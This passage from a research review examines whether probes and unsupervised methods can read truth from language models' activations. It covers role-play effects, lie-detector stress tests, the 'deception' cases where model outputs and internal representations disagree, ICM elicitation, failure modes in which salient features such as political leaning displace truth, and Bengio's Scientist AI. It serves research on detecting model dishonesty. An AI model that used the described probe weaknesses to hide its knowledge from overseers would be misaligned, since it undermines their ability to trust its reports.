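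The researchers replayed both conversations to the model, which hadn't written either of them. A version of the consciousness conversation that Gemma did take part in had much the same effect. When the text was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, which is hard to explain as a lasting change in what the model believes. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing.

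The flip appeared as soon as the probes could detect factuality at all, about a third of the way through the layers, and it remained in later ones. This counts against the compromise, because if the model formed a neutral view first and adjusted it later, the middle layers should have kept the ordinary reading. A neutral view could still exist along another direction, as the final-layer results for Bob suggest, but the probe didn't detect it.

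Explicit fiction had much less effect. After a replayed conversation in which a user asks for a story and receives one about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings for related questions hardly moved. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma also changed somewhat less than the largest, and the 4-billion one changed little. CCS was less robust than the probes trained with labels, and even on general facts it often did worse than chance after a long conversation.

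### Reading "Berlin" inside a role

Not every role changes the reading so much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B as Darwin and 14 other characters from the past, using false claims accepted in their time, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning the model to speak as a character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. The character's opinions still had some effect. Prompting the model to play a character lowered the scores of false claims, but for all 15 characters the drop was smaller for claims the character would have accepted than for claims the character would have rejected.

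The result also depends on the probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny basic facts. They then tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed, especially when true and false answers both appeared under the same character's prompt. Further tests separated truth from properties that often accompany it. In one, the prompt described a character who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13. In others, the false answer was the more probable one or the one that followed a formatting instruction. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests.

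A new linear probe passed all three. von Klinski and colleagues trained it on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions in the prompt, so that following instructions no longer coincided with answering truthfully. In these chat models, a signal for the facts can persist while the model plays a role, even though many probes miss it. But "the facts" here means what the model says when it answers as an ordinary assistant. A base model has no such default, so it is unclear what the equivalent signal would be, or whether it would be as easy to find.

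If base models behave like these chat models, a probe should still classify "The capital of France is Berlin" as false in an obvious novel. It is more likely to fail in a long first-person essay whose author insists that the capital has moved, because the model has to predict what that author would claim next. Checking the probe on a general fact such as 7 × 8 = 56 wouldn't reveal the problem, since Gemma's readings flipped for the claims under discussion but not for general facts. A better check would use related claims that the essay hasn't mentioned, such as where the French president lives.

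A text in which Nora says the capital of France is Berlin and Sam says it is Paris could be used to test whether a probe on a base model tracks truth or a speaker's belief. The text would then quote each of them saying that the French parliament meets in Berlin. A probe that tracks truth should give both quotations the same low score. If Nora's scores higher, the probe is responding either to what she believes or to how predictable the remark is coming from her. To separate these explanations, the text could have Sam first announce that he is about to lie, which would make his remark predictable without making him believe it.

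## Getting correct answers out of a base model

A competent base model gives the right answer when asked for the capital of France, so this example needs no special method. People would need to read or use an internal truth signal only when the model answers wrongly but its activations favour the right answer.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in two base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They asked each model directly, comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and trained a linear probe on its last-layer activations to recognise correct answers. The table shows accuracy for GPT-J, and its last column is for a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, with the weights chosen on separate questions.

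| Questions | Asking GPT-J | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe also beat GPT-2 XL's own answers on all three sets. Some researchers had interpreted such gaps as a kind of lying, in which the model represents the truth and outputs something else. Liu and colleagues checked this by sorting the disagreements according to how confident each side was:

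- Confabulation: the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues kept this word from earlier work and don't claim that the model intends anything.
- Heterogeneity: the model and the probe do well on different questions.

Most disagreements between the probes and the models' answers were confabulation or heterogeneity. Suppose GPT-J has only a faint trace of some obscure fact. A probe fitted to many labelled answers learns how much weight to give such traces, so it might give the right answer a probability of 0.55, while the model gives the wrong one 0.8. The probe is then correct even though the model barely represents the fact. In the experiments, the probes were well calibrated, while the models' own answers were badly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

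Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. GPT-J's direct answers on CREAK were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and suspect that better ones exist, especially for CREAK, so GPT-J may simply have handled the question format badly.

Probes also have the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, the fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points better on BoolQ.

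Even a confident disagreement between a base model's output and a probe of its activations wouldn't necessarily mean the model was lying. If the model predicts "Berlin" on a pupil's test paper while the probe reads "Paris", the model is predicting the pupil's answer, not deceiving anyone.

### Pushing the model towards the truth

If activations contain better answers than the model gives, changing them might improve what it writes. Kenneth Li and colleagues made the first well-known attempt at this in 2023, with inference-time intervention. They found the attention heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, then shifted those outputs in the "true" direction as the model wrote each token. This made LLaMA models, including the chat model Alpaca, more truthful on TruthfulQA.

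Later work suggests that such steering is limited. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness differs from the best direction for changing it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the plain difference between the true and false averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment).

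They also steered the models towards "unknown" on PopQA questions, which are often obscure. The models became 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to decline when they would otherwise have given a wrong answer that varied between attempts. For wrong answers that they repeated in at least four of five attempts, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering can therefore make a chat model withhold an uncertain guess, but it has little effect on a firmly held misconception. It rarely corrected an answer, even when the model had got the question right on another attempt.

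### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried something different. They had a base model label a whole set of statements itself, and searched for the labels that best fitted together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives every possible labelling a score:

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled statements}) \;-\; I$$

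Here $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ is its label ("True" or "False"), and $I$ counts contradictions between labels. The sum measures mutual predictability. For each statement, the researchers put all the other statements and their labels in the prompt and measure the probability the model gives to that statement's label. The constant $\alpha$, which sets the balance between mutual predictability and the contradiction count, starts at 50.

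This example uses four statements: France's capital is Paris, France's capital is Berlin, Italy's capital is Rome, and Italy's capital is Madrid. The rule is that exactly one statement about each country is true. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability part | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" for Paris and Rome only | 0.97 | −6.1 | 0 | −6.1 |
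| "True" for Berlin and Madrid only | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| "True" for all four | 0.98 | −4.0 | 4 | −8.0 |

(The 4 appears because the formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) Logical consistency alone can't distinguish the first two rows, which is the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues showed in contrast-consistent search (CCS). Predictability can, because a base model is trained on text that uses the words "True" and "False", so it predicts the reversed labels less well. Logical consistency then rules out the trivial solution in the last row.

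Real datasets have far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few statements at random, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement, which may already have a label, and give it whichever label the model finds more likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two statements involved and keep the best.
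4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, keep the change only with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With the settings Wen and colleagues used, the search has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2 at the start, and about a 21% chance at the thousandth step. This lets it move away from a bad set of labels early on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B fell only moderately.

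The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the labels it had produced. For comparison, the last column shows results for the same base model fine-tuned instead on the benchmarks' own answers for the first two tasks and on crowdworkers' judgements for the third.

| Task | Base model | Asked directly | CCS | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
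| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

This is a very large gain on TruthfulQA from labels the model supplied itself. People still chose the questions, the wording "I think this claim is" and the rule against contradictions, but none of these reveals which answers are right, so that information must have come from pretraining.

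It is less clear whether all of it was information about truth. TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in length, hedging and the use of negation, so a labelling could become more predictable by following these differences in style. Llama's pretraining data might also have included the benchmark. Wen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the model did so poorly when asked directly.

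Wen and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps explain why ICM works. They took correct labels and made some wrong at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts that used these labels as examples gave much worse results than prompts that used ICM's. The model must therefore find it easier to learn the task despite ICM's mistakes, or those mistakes must fit a pattern it already follows. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of what is correct. If so, the mistakes would be consistent with one another, which would make them hard to detect using the model's own judgments.

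*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of such methods. It treats the pretrained model as a code in which likely sets of answers have short descriptions, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description. Choosing that set discourages arbitrary answers, much as preferring simple curves helps a statistician avoid fitting noise, but a well-known myth can also have a short description.

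ICM also can't find a concept that doesn't stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. That is unsurprising for such an arbitrary preference, but it raises the question of what ICM finds when something in a dataset stands out more than truth does.

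### When something else stands out more than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, its Fellows Program and the independent research training programme MATS, studied that question in the base models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They used bootstrapped prompting rather than ICM. This related method takes less compute: a model labels the examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels the examples again. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had compared ICM with simple methods like this in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, and bootstrapping gave labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tested CCS, a related probe without labels, and a probe trained only on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

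In one test, the 8B model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. The researchers added a remark that a professor favoured one of the solutions, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the drop seems to depend on how much the irrelevant feature stands out to the model.

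A more realistic test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had labels for accuracy and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Although the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that agreed better with the statements' politics than with their accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of many probes.

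This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a base model as a fact-checker. The researchers named the property they wanted in the question, in plain English, but the methods found a different one.

#### Lopsided data

Many practical uses involve looking for rare cases, such as one malicious program among thousands of safe ones. CCS has a particular problem with such data because it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version of a claim, and does the same for "No", to remove the difference in wording. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference in truth.

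CCS did get significantly worse when all the maths solutions in its training data were correct. By the same reasoning, it should also have got worse when they were all wrong, but it did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues cannot explain this.

They also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use those sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70B model.

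This suggests a general signal, since "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" has nothing to do with malware, but a difference in style might have helped the probe. A weaker AI model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. With the 8B model, the same probe reached only 0.67.

#### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for a model, and others have no factual answer. A good method should give these a middling score. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values and measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths:

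$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ stands for the maths scores, $P$ for the politics scores, and $\mu$ for the average of each. If a method gives half the statements of each kind a score of 1 and the other half −1, the result is 0.5, meaning that the method scores politics as confidently as maths. If the maths scores stay at ±1 but the politics scores are ±0.2, the result is 0.96.

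With the 70B model, every method scored below 0.6, although some separated correct from incorrect maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same work, Canavan and colleagues add that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal statements as correct. Such labels are highly predictable and obey the rule against contradictions.

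#### Two attempted remedies

One remedy was to train a single probe both to satisfy the CCS loss on the hard questions and to classify the easy statements correctly. The easy labels would ideally rule out concepts other than truth. The other remedy was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some would track truth even if the most prominent one didn't. The researchers weighted each probe by how well it agreed with the others or by how well it did on the easy statements.

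Combining probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations solved the problem with political leaning. It failed on online comments, where the methods were supposed to detect whether a comment was sexually explicit but kept detecting whether it was toxic. Neither remedy worked reliably on all three challenges.

### With and without an answer key

All of the successes so far in getting correct answers out of base models have been on science exams, common misconceptions and school maths, where people can check the answers against a key.

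Wen and colleagues come closest to showing a result beyond human ability. They gave base models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which author was male. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time. A model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, as was one trained on the correct labels. So the method can extract a skill that its users lack. But the researchers knew it had worked because the bloggers had stated their gender.

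Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The judge was another Anthropic model, so this test also relied on an existing standard.

A good benchmark score gives little assurance that a method will work on questions nobody can check. Canavan and colleagues point out that the method might fail on those questions without anyone noticing, because people use it when they have no answer key. Without PolitiFact's verdicts, the labels that tracked politics would have looked confident and consistent.

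### Marking who said what

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks the difficulty should be removed before training begins. He holds that a question to an ordinary language model can only be a question about what some person would say. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that current models do represent truth internally, because it is useful, and then distort it for other purposes. Bengio agreed completely, but later said that "it's not enough to represent truth internally", because the model also has to learn a language in which people can ask about it.

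His proposal, Scientist AI, would train a model on much the same text as today's models, but with each item rewritten in one of two forms. Most text becomes a record of a communication act, such as "Someone wrote on this website, on this date, that the capital of France is Berlin". That record is true whatever the capital is. The second form, "It is true that …", is only for proved theorems, program outputs, direct measurements, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate.

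The hypotheses are the important part. When the model has to account for someone's having written that the capital of France is Berlin, the training procedure makes it consider the latent variable "It is true that the capital of France is Berlin" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as the writer's being confused or joking. The model doesn't have to decide whether the claim is true, but it has to give it a probability. Users can later ask about any claim in the same form. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

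$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D),$$

where $y$ is the claim, $x$ is the context, and $D$ is the whole collection of rewritten text.

Bengio's version would separate the question of whether a claim is true from the question of whether people will say it. Suppose a model starts with even odds that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that 90% of people would say so if it were true and 60% if it were false. Each person who says it multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten people raise the probability to 98%. A government document that is a thousand times more likely to exist if the capital is somewhere else then lowers the probability to about 5%. A model that predicts what the next person will say should still favor "Sydney".

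The calculation also shows that the label "someone said" doesn't by itself keep a model from accepting a false claim. Without the document, ten people making the claim were enough for the model to accept it. Bengio expects a model to attribute flat-Earth claims to a group of people with a false belief, because that explains the text better than a flat planet does, given everything else the model has read. That works when there is other evidence and the model can account for why people repeat one another.

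#### Objections and replies

Wiblin objected that today's models rarely endorse conspiracy theories, even ones that appear often online. Bengio agreed, provided the model understands the theory and isn't imitating someone who believes it. But he argued that models still absorb biases that most people share, for which there is no well-known debunking to learn from.

Bengio said the model can't do without verified claims altogether, though he cares little about which theorems are used. They are meant to teach the model what the "It is true that" form means, so that people can use that form for history or psychology, where almost nothing is verified. He doesn't expect a small share of errors among the verified claims to matter.

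The proposal depends on that step from theorems to people. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers relied on a similar step on a smaller scale, and its results were mixed. A model might learn that "It is true that" means "an informed author would treat this as settled", which fits every theorem as well as truth does. Bengio gives two reasons to expect better. He argues that the best explanations of what people say refer to how the world is, as scientific theories do. He also expects the model to give a probability far from 0 and 1 if it can't work out an answer. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for political values, but they used ordinary base models, so the results don't test his training objective.

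In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, and he named drift in the meaning of the latent variables. He can't completely rule it out, and he suggests tests that compare their meaning with the one an ordinary language model would give them. Such tests could catch a model that uses "capital" oddly, but they would help less with a question like what causes stomach ulcers, asked before 1980, when the ordinary answer was wrong.

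In the same talk, he concedes that the proposal doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report everything it knows. The model might have worked something out and still answer "unknown". He claims that its confident answers would be trustworthy, given enough data and computing power. He thinks this is enough for safety, since people can refuse any action the model doesn't confidently rate as harmless.

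Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on the data, the model's design and its starting assumptions, and never on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, under stated assumptions. It doesn't establish that "It is true that" will keep its meaning on new subjects. They also specify what the rewriting of the text must achieve, but don't give a finished procedure for it.

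Training experiments give mixed evidence on whether labels like these would work. The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues distinguished Alice's answers from Bob's using only the name. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on statements that an alias "is not" a famous person, the model answered questions about that person's life as though the label had said "is". A model could similarly treat a statement as fact even when the text labels it as somebody's claim.

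Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on the same data, some in the ordinary way and some with his method, and compare their honesty and ability. He also wants to fine-tune existing base models on the rewritten text, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Capitals such as Paris would be a poor test because ordinary base models already get them right. A better test would use false claims that most of the training text supports but a few documents, read carefully, contradict.
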